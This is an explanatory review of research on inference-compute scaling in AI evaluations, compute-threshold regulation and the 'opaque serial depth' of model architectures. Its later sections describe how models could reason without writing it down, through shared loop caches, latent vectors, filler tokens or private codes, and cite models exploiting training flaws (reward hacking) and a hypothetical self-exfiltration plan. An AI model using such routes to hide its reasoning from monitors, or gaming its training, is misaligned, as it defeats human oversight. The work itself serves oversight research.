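slope at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 63% at 10 million, the slope is 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues call a slope below 1 point a plateau.

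That threshold is very low. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two late successes out of 500 attempts are enough for a curve to count as still rising. On FrontierMath, which has 12 problems, one late success is enough. The size of the slope is therefore more informative than the label "still rising".

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The researchers compared scores at their caps with scores at the budgets published tests typically use. Some tests limit time or turns (calls to the model) instead of tokens, so they estimated how many tokens their own models had used by that limit. Where usual budgets vary, the table gives the largest.

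| Benchmark | Usual budget | Cap | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

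The last column adjusts for how much the budget grew. TerminalBench's unadjusted gain looks tiny because the cap was only 37% above the largest usual budget. Its gain per tenfold increase was larger than that of Humanity's Last Exam, though extrapolating from such a small increase gives only a rough estimate. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the cap. On HealthBench, a budget 625 times as large added almost nothing.

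SWE-Bench Pro gained little because some testers already allow up to 16 million tokens. Software engineering does benefit from a large budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 follow-up, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

The error bars for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are almost as large as the gains. Some of that uncertainty probably reflects differences between models, since the two oldest levelled off early on FrontierMath while newer ones mostly kept improving. The FrontierMath result is also weak because it comes from 12 public problems, which the newer models may have seen in training.

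The cybersecurity results are more consistent. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an earlier experiment with the security company Irregular, in which models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested models on The Last Ones, an attack scenario that would take a human expert about 20 hours. They found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau. McFadyen and colleagues, who included newer models, found that two of five had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it got stuck early in the attack and Mythos Preview after completing most of it.

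### Small budgets cut off the longest tasks

A fixed budget affects long tasks more than short ones. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any tested model needed to solve it, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. Tasks that take people longer generally took more tokens, although individual tasks varied widely. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

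AISI describes the number of tokens a task needs as a power law in the time the task takes a person, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. It also says that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, while an hour-long one needs millions. These figures are inconsistent, because going from thousands to millions is roughly a thousandfold increase, and even an exponent of 1 would give a sixtyfold one. It is safer to conclude only that longer tasks need more tokens.

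Evaluators who use a small token budget can underestimate how fast AI is improving as well as what current models can do. A model's 80% time horizon is the time humans take to complete tasks that the model solves 80% of the time. AISI estimates that, on its cybersecurity tasks, the best models have a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the preceding year, the upward trend in this horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

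### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can score higher because it solves harder tasks, because it uses fewer tokens, or because it succeeds more often on tasks that older models sometimes solved. McFadyen and colleagues separated these three effects:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts.
- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens it needs for a task within its reach.
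- **Reliability** is the share of attempts that succeed on such a task.

They then estimated how each had changed between the oldest and the newest model, for a task of average difficulty. (The Last Ones is missing because it is a single task.)

| Benchmark | Change in reach | Change in tokens per solved task | Change in reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | No clear change | +61 points |
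| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 points | −75% | +22 points |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | −33% | +15 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | No clear change | +22 points |
| HealthBench | +10 points | −49% | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 points | −19% | +10 points |

Newer models had greater reach on every benchmark, and on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks the gains were largest on hard tasks. A small budget can easily hide gains on hard tasks. If a model learns to solve an old task with half the tokens, it will still score higher on a short test, but a new ability to solve a 30-million-token task won't raise its score.

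Comparing efficiency is difficult because newer models solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model could solve. They still found savings on four of the five benchmarks that had enough such tasks, though the saving on capture-the-flag tasks fell from 75% to 60%.

Progress is also uneven. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

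### One long attempt or ten short ones

Testers can use 10 million tokens on one attempt or split them across ten separate attempts of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on the five main benchmarks. They counted a task as solved if any of the attempts succeeded, and averaged the results over the six models.

| Benchmark | One attempt with the whole budget | Ten attempts with a tenth each | Total budget at which ten attempts overtake one |
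|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million tokens |

At the full budget, ten short attempts did better on every benchmark. On the two question-and-answer benchmarks, they did much better, and they started doing better at small budgets. The other three require a long series of actions, so splitting the budget helps only if a tenth of it is enough for real progress.

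Newer models gained less from splitting the compute budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. Opus 4.6 also did better this way on TerminalBench. Testers who run only short attempts may therefore underestimate the newest models most.

The comparison also favours ten attempts by assuming that someone can recognise the right one. On HealthBench, grading errors may also exaggerate the gain. The answers were graded by GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, and the differences between its scores and those of two stronger graders had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors average out, but ten attempts give ten chances for a mediocre answer to be graded too highly.

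### Equal tokens, unequal serial depth

Two tests with the same token budget can allow very different amounts of serial reasoning. The simplest reason is that ten attempts of 1 million tokens each cannot contain a chain longer than 1 million tokens, while a single attempt of 10 million tokens can.

AISI's budgets count both the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes, but only the written ones add serial depth. An agent calls the model again after each action, with the record so far as input, so the same text counts against the budget many times.

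Suppose each call reads the record and writes 1,000 tokens, and the budget is 10 million tokens, counting both reading and writing. If the record averages 100,000 tokens, the model can make about 99 calls and write 99,000 tokens. If it averages 20,000, the model can make about 476 calls and write 476,000 tokens, so its chain of reasoning can be almost five times as long.

This rereading adds up quickly on SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 50 turns take about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns about 16 million. Five times as many turns took 34 times as many tokens, presumably because the record kept growing.

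Tools make the comparison even harder. A model can use very few tokens to write a program that runs a billion steps in sequence. AISI let tool calls run for up to three minutes on the benchmarks that allowed tools, so those scores reflect the serial depth of the model and its computer together.

To tell how much serial reasoning a test allowed, a reader needs to know the number of written tokens in the longest attempt, the number of turns and the limits on tools. Published sources often omit these details. Of the 61 that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 42 gave no token budget and 57 gave no limit on turns.

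### Plateaus that come from the test

A curve may level off because the model has reached its limit or because the test prevents further progress. In the condition without feedback, 92% to 100% of attempts on every main benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept giving the same answer, so most attempts never reached the token cap. A better prompt or another way of organising the search might have produced new ideas. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple agent design throughout and describe their results as a lower bound.

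Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Allowing more submissions raised the score by 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when they were not. With feedback, a model can try plausible answers until one is accepted. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions for this reason, but they note that many attempts still consisted largely of trying short answers one after another.

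Correctness feedback is realistic when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or verifying a formal proof. A doctor or a policy analyst usually has no such check. The results with feedback therefore overstate what a larger budget would achieve in many ordinary uses.

### What this means for tests of dangerous abilities

Developers and governments test whether models could help with serious harm, such as a major cyberattack. A low score is reassuring only if it has stopped rising with more compute and the test gave the model a fair chance. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might succeed 30% with 50 million. The higher success rate could be enough to move the model into a higher risk category.

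Feedback on correctness is easier to get in cybersecurity tests than elsewhere, because an attacker can often see whether an attack worked. AISI expects smaller gains from extra compute where feedback is slow or unreliable.

The right budget also depends on which attacker the test is meant to represent. A criminal with little money may be limited to a small budget, while a government can pay for a very large one. Ord notes that someone who steals a model to solve a few important problems can afford far more inference per problem than a company that serves millions of users. Testers should therefore look at results across the whole range of budgets, including small ones, which show what poorly funded attackers could do.

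A single long attempt is still fairly cheap. In the experiment with Irregular, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average, and each cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. The total grows quickly with more models and benchmarks, and extra spending on hard tasks brings diminishing returns. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If the example above followed this pattern, going from 30% to about 41% would take 200 million tokens per attempt.

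One way to choose a budget is to calculate the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to finish, falls as more succeed, and rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical, but an attacker who needs only one success may be willing to pay much more.

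AISI is also looking for "minimum informative budgets", at which a model's performance stops improving, and for ways to predict results at large budgets from runs at small ones. It has released a tool called optstop that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise. But a budget that seems unrealistic now may become realistic. If the cost of a given result keeps falling 13-fold a year, an attack that costs $10,000 in compute today will cost about $60 in two years.

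### Thresholds in training compute

Several laws and proposals set which models need special oversight based on training compute. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations, used to train a model.

| Rule | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Enacted in 2025 |
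| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked |
| Proposed international agreements | Bans above 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP | Proposals only |

The last row comes from *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals. Four name specific thresholds, and two of those four would also cap processing speed, which could restrict inference as well as training.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" and requires its provider to assess and reduce that risk. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access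 to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Amendments adopted in May 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The compute threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by July 2025 France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold, partly to reduce the burden on their own companies. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold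 within months.

### The case against training thresholds

Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the compute thresholds in the EU Act, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging rules ignore inference. Ansari cites research on four ways to build a powerful model below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a smaller model, or use more inference. Only the last needs no additional training compute.

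In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. This is optimistic, because only one of the techniques in the previous section made up for a thousandfold difference in training compute, and it needed a million times as much inference compute. Ord adds that current methods often reach a plateau, after which extra compute doesn't help. Making up for a smaller difference is more realistic, and it may be enough for a model just below a threshold to match one above it.

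Thresholds are also hard to verify. Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), finds that neither the EU nor the US rules came with an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report.

### The case for keeping them

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute thresholds because training compute is measurable and lets regulators step in early. Developers have to plan large training runs in advance, before there is a model to test. Thresholds also spare most small developers the cost of compliance.

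Ord argues for keeping compute thresholds despite the weaker link between training compute and ability, because the largest models can also use extra inference and will probably remain the most capable. Ansari also wants to keep them, as a first filter to identify models for closer examination.

That seems right, but the filter has to be low enough. Raising the EU's training-compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would avoid regulating many models that are no longer near the frontier. It would also exempt models in that range while longer reasoning is making them more capable. Those models may then never get a test that shows what they can do with a large inference budget.

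### Ways to take inference into account

Regulators could set a lower compute threshold for models trained to reason at length. Ord suggests that a rule could cover all models above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training and reasoning models above 10²⁴. This would cover more of the relevant models, but regulators would have to define which training counts as preparation for long reasoning.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, which matches the idea of an exchange rate between the two. Developers know how much compute they used for training, but users decide how much inference to buy after the model's release. A regulator would therefore have to choose a maximum for inference compute, and nobody could enforce it for a model with published weights.

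Regulators could also monitor inference directly, for example through the companies that rent out computing power. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict it and found that commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. None was adequate against a well-resourced state that runs its own models. Monitoring individual queries also raises privacy problems that monitoring a training run does not. In addition, people can run open models on their own hardware.

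Rules could instead depend on what a model can do. Ord notes that the EU Act already lets the AI Office designate a model based on its capabilities, which SB 53 does not allow. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute, and the European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the code.

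A capability threshold still has to specify a test budget. If a law applied to models that succeed on at least 20% of certain cyberattack tasks, AISI's example model would be exempt when tested with 2 million tokens and covered when tested with 50 million.

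## How much reasoning can a model do without writing it down?

A token budget limits the reasoning a model writes down, but every forward pass also contains reasoning that nobody can read. In a standard transformer, an unwritten chain of steps ends after about 100 layers, however long the response gets. Some newer designs lift this limit and could let a model take thousands of times as many steps in a row without writing any down.

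### The argument from necessity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought can reveal what a model is doing. A model may write its reasoning down out of habit, even when it doesn't need to. Or it may have to, because the task takes more dependent steps than a single forward pass allows. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training, but nobody knows how often such a model needed to write its plan down. Habit is the weaker protection because a model could lose it after learning that someone reads its reasoning, or because developers reward short chains.

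The argument from necessity concerns the harms people worry about most. A model that secretly copies itself to another computer, for example, probably has to plan, and planning takes working memory for intermediate results. In a standard transformer, only the text can provide that memory for a long chain of reasoning, so part of any long enough plan must be written there.

The architecture forces a model to write out some of its reasoning, but people may not be able to understand what it writes, since the model could use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues consider this unlikely by default, because pre-training on human writing teaches a model to use words much as people do. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers could make the text less readable, even if the architecture stayed the same.

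The argument also leaves open how long a chain of reasoning can get before a model must write some of it down. Answering that requires measuring how much reasoning a model can do between two written tokens.

### Google DeepMind's measure

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind define opaque serial depth precisely. They treat a whole response as one large circuit, with a copy of the network for each token, and mark the points that people can read. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between readable points.

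Counting layers would be simpler, but nobody has defined exactly what a layer is, and an attention layer does more steps in sequence than a plain multiplication by weights. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count gates instead, and they allow two kinds:

- a gate that combines two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger one
- a gate that applies a reasonably smooth function, or one made of smooth pieces, to a single number

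An exponential and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, therefore each count as one step. All numbers have the same fixed precision.

Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one:

depth of a network = the smallest possible value, over all circuits of polynomial size that compute the same function, of the longest path through the circuit

Here "polynomial" means polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. Without this limit, the measure would be useless, because a gigantic lookup table can replace any network. The table's depth is only about the length of the input, even if the network takes a billion steps in a row.

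Finding the shallowest circuit is infeasible in practice, but any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's own code describes such a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a depth-first search that starts at a readable point and traces every path back towards the inputs, adding up the depth of each operation and stopping each path at the next readable point. A sum of n numbers adds log₂ n levels, rounded up.

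Their example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add up | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total depth is 9. If each hidden layer had eight units, the network would need 80 multiplications instead of 24, but its depth would rise only to 11.

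Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens and each have a depth of 169. The other four attend to the whole text and each have a depth of 181 at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Reading in a token and choosing the next one adds 48. Doubling the length of the text would add 8 to the total. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth.

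The researchers also wrote a program that computes a bound from a model's code in seconds. Its bounds are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand, because it misses some ways to shorten the circuit. They used it to compare Gemma 3 12B with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small networks. The bound was 11,268 for Gemma and 4,096 for the mixture-of-experts model, and they concluded that such models are probably shallower. But the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers, compared with Gemma's 48, and they ran it on 512 tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) later used the same program on the Gemma 4 family and found the opposite order, with bounds of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for the ordinary one with 31 billion.

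### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user. They suggest judging each point by whether someone who sees only that point can answer questions about the model's reasoning, or by what training optimised the point for.

Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a fixed rule that a developer can apply before training a model. They call the resulting measure NLS depth. A point in the computation counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

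- Pre-training taught the model to imitate human material there, such as text, code or images.
- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning in pre-training, apart from a few markers with a clear purpose, such as the one that ends a text.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats these tokens as a different kind of data.

The last condition closes a loophole. A developer could convert a model's internal vectors into a page of English-looking text after each step, then convert the page back into vectors for the next step. The page would use readable characters but encode arbitrary numbers.

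Sheffield and colleagues also require that training not send corrections backwards through the tokens, although they think their other conditions already imply this. In ordinary training, choosing a token blocks these corrections. If they could get through, training would gradually turn each token into whatever most helps the next pass, regardless of what the word means to people.

An agent can keep notes, summarise its own history or exchange messages with other agents without increasing its NLS depth, as long as it does so in text. People and programs that the model works with do not count as part of the system.

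The gates in this measure are more powerful than those in Google DeepMind's and can compute any function of two 32-bit values. The circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates. Sheffield and colleagues set a fixed limit because "polynomial size" is defined only for a family of ever larger networks, not for a single model.

### A formula for standard transformers

For a transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens, NLS depth is roughly

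L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. In each layer, four sums in a row run over about d numbers. One produces the queries, keys and values, another combines the results of attention, and the last two belong to the small network that follows. Averaging the values adds log₂ S levels. Comparing a query with a key takes 7 levels if each has about 128 numbers. Another 2 come from the middle of the small network, which is usually four times as wide as the rest, and 8 come from smaller operations. These add up to the 17.

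For a model with 100 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the base-2 logarithms of the vector length and text length are 13 and 17. The NLS depth is therefore 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the text length adds 100, doubling the vector length adds 400, and doubling the number of layers adds 8,600. The NLS depth is the same whether the model writes one token or ten thousand.

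If the same model takes 1,000 steps of latent reasoning, passing vectors instead of words from each step to the next, its depth is 8.6 million.

These numbers are not counts of reasoning steps, because most of the 86 levels in each layer are rounds of addition, and a step that a person would recognise may take one layer or several.

Estimates of serial depth also depend on the counting method. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 1,976 and a detailed count by Redwood Research gives 1,954, less than half of Google DeepMind's 4,490. The Redwood circuit feeds two 16-bit numbers into a gate as one value, merges neighbouring operations, and runs in parallel some steps that are sequential in Google DeepMind's count. A comparison between two models is meaningful only if the same method produced both numbers.

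### Slow growth in open models

According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open-weight model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. They would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Redwood Research finds that depth grows roughly with the fourth root of active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. If active parameters grow with the square root of training compute, as the Chinchilla study recommended, and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, then depth grows by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year and doubles in about three and a half years. A developer can double depth immediately by running every layer twice.

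Two recent models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, stand out. Kimi-K3 is deeper for its number of layers because it replaces some ordinary attention with a form that updates a stored state token by token, which Redwood Research considers somewhat worrying. Most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth comes from a trivial procedure that rescales 16 numbers in many small rounds, twice in every layer. Over 61 layers, this adds 12,200 to the depth of the path that runs through every use of the procedure. The procedure has no learned parameters, so it could hardly carry out hidden planning, and Redwood Research treats the high result as a flaw in the measure. Without the procedure, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter.

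### Depth by architecture

The table applies the analyses by Brown-Cohen et al. and Sheffield et al. to the example model with a depth of 8,600 per pass. The numbers are rough because a real model of each type would also differ in other ways.

| Design | What carries unwritten results forward | Depth of the example model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Nothing leads back to the first layer | 8,600 |
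| Mamba | A state that the model updates by a simple linear rule | Moderately above 8,600 |
| Classic recurrent network | A state that the model updates by a more complex rule | On the order of 1.7 million for 131,072 tokens |
| Looped transformer, 8 loops | Vectors that go through the same layers again before each token | 68,800 |
| Latent reasoning, 1,000 steps | Vectors that replace written tokens | 8.6 million |
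| Diffusion with only text between steps | Nothing but text | About 8,600 |
| Diffusion with vectors between steps, 48 steps | Vectors that accompany the text | About 413,000 |
| Stored vectors that later sessions can read | The memory itself | No fixed limit |

Mamba and classic recurrent networks both read a text one token at a time and keep a running state. Mamba's updates are linear, and two linear updates in a row merge into one, so a circuit can combine them in pairs, as it can with permutations. The definition concerns the function a model computes, so this shallow circuit counts even if the software runs the updates one by one. Nobody knows how to merge a classic recurrent network's updates this way, so its depth grows with every token.

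Latent reasoning takes several forms. Meta's COCONUT feeds the final vector of one pass into the first layer of the next. Another method gives the model an extra vocabulary of invented tokens, which it learns to use. These tokens are discrete, like words, but they have no human meaning, so they count as opaque under the NLS rule.

A third form passes on a blend of several likely words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the blend as readable, because a person can list the words in it and training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never saw such blends in pre-training. After 1,000 steps of this kind, the example model has a depth of 8,600 if the blend counts as readable and 8.6 million if it doesn't.

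### Looped transformers

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish et al., 2025) argues that reducing every intermediate result to a single word is wasteful. The paper's looped model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers. Two layers read the input, a block of four runs repeatedly, and two more produce the next token. With 32 loops, the model runs the equivalent of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Its depth is about 10,700 under the formula for standard transformers, more than that of the 100-layer example.

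Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training so that users could choose the number later. As loops were added, accuracy on GSM8K's word problems kept improving after accuracy on a quiz about science facts had levelled off, which fits the idea that loops add reasoning rather than knowledge. The model can also stop looping once its prediction settles, and with this rule it used about 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

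The intermediate results are vectors, which do not resemble human writing and do not show up in the model's text. When the researchers plotted the vectors for individual tokens, many moved towards a fixed point, but others, such as those for a number in a word problem, circled in orbits.

### When loops share a cache

In the usual kind of looped model, the cache has separate entries for each loop. The fifth loop at a new token reads what the fifth loop produced at earlier tokens, so results from a late loop can reach an earlier loop only as text. With 32 loops, Huginn can chain at most 132 layers of computation without writing down an intermediate result.

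But separate entries take a lot of memory. As *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out, the cache grows in proportion to the number of loops, so 32 loops take 32 times the space for the looped layers. Geiping and colleagues therefore tried giving each token a fixed number of slots. With 16 slots, the 17th loop overwrites the entry of the first, the 18th overwrites the second, and so on. This opens a path that skips the text:

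1. At one token, loop 17 stores its result in the slot that loop 1 used before.
2. At the next token, loop 1 reads that slot.
3. The model works on the result for 16 more loops, and loop 17 stores the new version in the slot of this token.
4. Loop 1 at the following token picks it up from there.

Each token can add 16 loops of four layers to the chain of sequential computation, so 1,000 tokens can add about 64,000 layers, although no token gets more than 32 loops. The model has to write something to get the next token's loops, but the words can be filler. Filler adds no depth in a standard transformer, but in this looped model it could support a long calculation that nobody sees.

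Geiping and colleagues also tested a more direct shortcut, starting each new token's loops from the previous token's final vector instead of from random numbers. This saved one or two loops per token on average. It also turns the looped model into a latent reasoner, since the vector passes from token to token without becoming text.

These experiments do not show that Huginn uses its cache for hidden reasoning. The researchers trained it with separate cache entries and introduced sharing only afterwards. With four shared slots, it scored 5.86 on a conversation test, compared with 5.63 without sharing. Sharing saved memory with no obvious loss of performance, so developers have a good reason to adopt it. A model trained with sharing from the start could learn to use the extra path.

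### Is DiffusionGemma 28.6 times deeper, or 1.1 times?

A text diffusion model writes many tokens at once and revises them together. Google's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and improves the whole canvas in up to 48 steps. Each step passes the current tokens to the next, along with a vector for each position that blends the words the model predicts are likely there.

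Engels and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, calculated the model's opaque serial depth with a context of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | What counts as readable | Upper bound | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) | All written tokens | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Only the finished text | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma | Everything passed between steps | 23,571 | 1.1 |

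The larger ratio is a worst case. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which reduces its depth to about a third of the worst-case depth, or roughly ten times that of Gemma 4.

To test whether the vectors are readable, the researchers kept only the words in them with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. They then examined these words in responses to 800 chat prompts. Even in the earliest steps, more than 85% were words that appeared in the final text in the same position or within ten positions of it, or words with a similar meaning. So the vectors seem to hold mostly guesses about the finished text.

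In other experiments, however, a looser filter that kept the eight most likely words at each position let through many unrelated words in the late steps. Engels and colleagues could not rule out that these words carry hidden reasoning. Either way, DiffusionGemma counts as a deep model under the NLS rule. Sheffield and colleagues expect such vectors to become harder to interpret as models grow.

The model also did some of its reasoning in text that it later erased. In one test, it had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the following numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". The finished text doesn't show the 3, so the ratio of 1.1 applies only to an overseer who keeps and reads the intermediate versions.

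Even then, the overseer may not see why a version changed. A chain of thought usually presents steps in an order people can follow, but a canvas can change everywhere at once. The model was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and to put the answer before the reasoning. It first wrote 9, then filled in the reasoning further down the canvas and changed the answer to 8.

Engels and colleagues also had other models try to infer facts about DiffusionGemma's behaviour from its chain of thought and answer. The models did about as well as they did with Gemma 4. This may be partly because long responses take several canvases, and only finished text passes from one canvas to the next.

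### Why more diffusion steps may add little depth

The figure of 608,016 seems to conflict with a theorem by Liu and colleagues. They prove that a diffusion model whose network is in TC0, the complexity class that bounds what a single forward pass can compute, can solve only problems in TC0, even with infinitely many steps. If so, 48 steps should add little to what one pass can do.

The theorem relies on how quickly diffusion converges. A well-trained model learns to reproduce a fixed probability distribution over outputs, and more steps only bring it closer to that distribution. After T steps, the remaining error is at most about d/T, where d measures how complex the output is. If the output is a single token, d does not grow with the input, so the model needs the same number of steps to reach a given accuracy however long the input is. Each step is a constant-depth pass, so the total depth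 is also constant.

The theorem has two conditions that a model like DiffusionGemma may not meet. First, the complexity of the output must stay fixed, but a canvas can hold intermediate results, and harder problems may need more of them. Second, the network must have learned its distribution well, but reinforcement learning for correct answers optimizes for a different goal and could teach a model to use each step for the next part of a calculation.

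Other theoretical work studies masked diffusion models, which start from blanks and fill them in over repeated steps. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) relates them to looped transformers with padding. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that, in this comparison, the blanks provide storage and the repeated steps provide depth. Such a model can gain serial depth if the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' theorem, which concerns a small output of fixed complexity.

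The figure of 608,016 is the length of a path through the circuit as Google built it. The theorem implies that a much shallower circuit would give the same answers for some tasks. This is consistent with the depth calculation, because 608,016 is an upper bound on the depth needed.

Current diffusion models appear to gain little from very long runs. Liu and colleagues cite a language model that predicted text about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024, and DiffusionGemma usually stops long before its limit. DiffusionGemma's hidden reasoning is therefore probably much shorter than the ratio of 28.6 suggests, though this might not hold for a future model trained to use every step.

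### How far to trust the measure

An upper bound on serial depth helps rule out long hidden plans. But nobody knows how much depth a given plan needs, so researchers cannot yet name a safe level. A high bound also does not show that a model reasons in secret. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 16 numbers are an example.

NLS depth also doesn't depend on how legible the text is, so it stays the same if reinforcement learning turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues chose this because nobody can predict before training how legible the text will be. They considered requiring legible English, but developers might then train models to produce clean-looking text that no longer reflects the models' reasoning. Another option is to paraphrase the chain of thought and check whether the model still performs as well. This would reveal some private codes, but it is also possible only after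 training.

Depth describes what an architecture allows, but a trained model may use only a fraction of it, and training can change that fraction. Some researchers have trained models to do reasoning in one forward pass that previously took several written steps, which removes those steps from the text without changing the depth. A shallow model trained on a deep model's outputs may also pick up skills it would not have developed by itself, such as hiding messages in ordinary sentences. Evaluators therefore need to test what models can do without writing, in addition to measuring depth.

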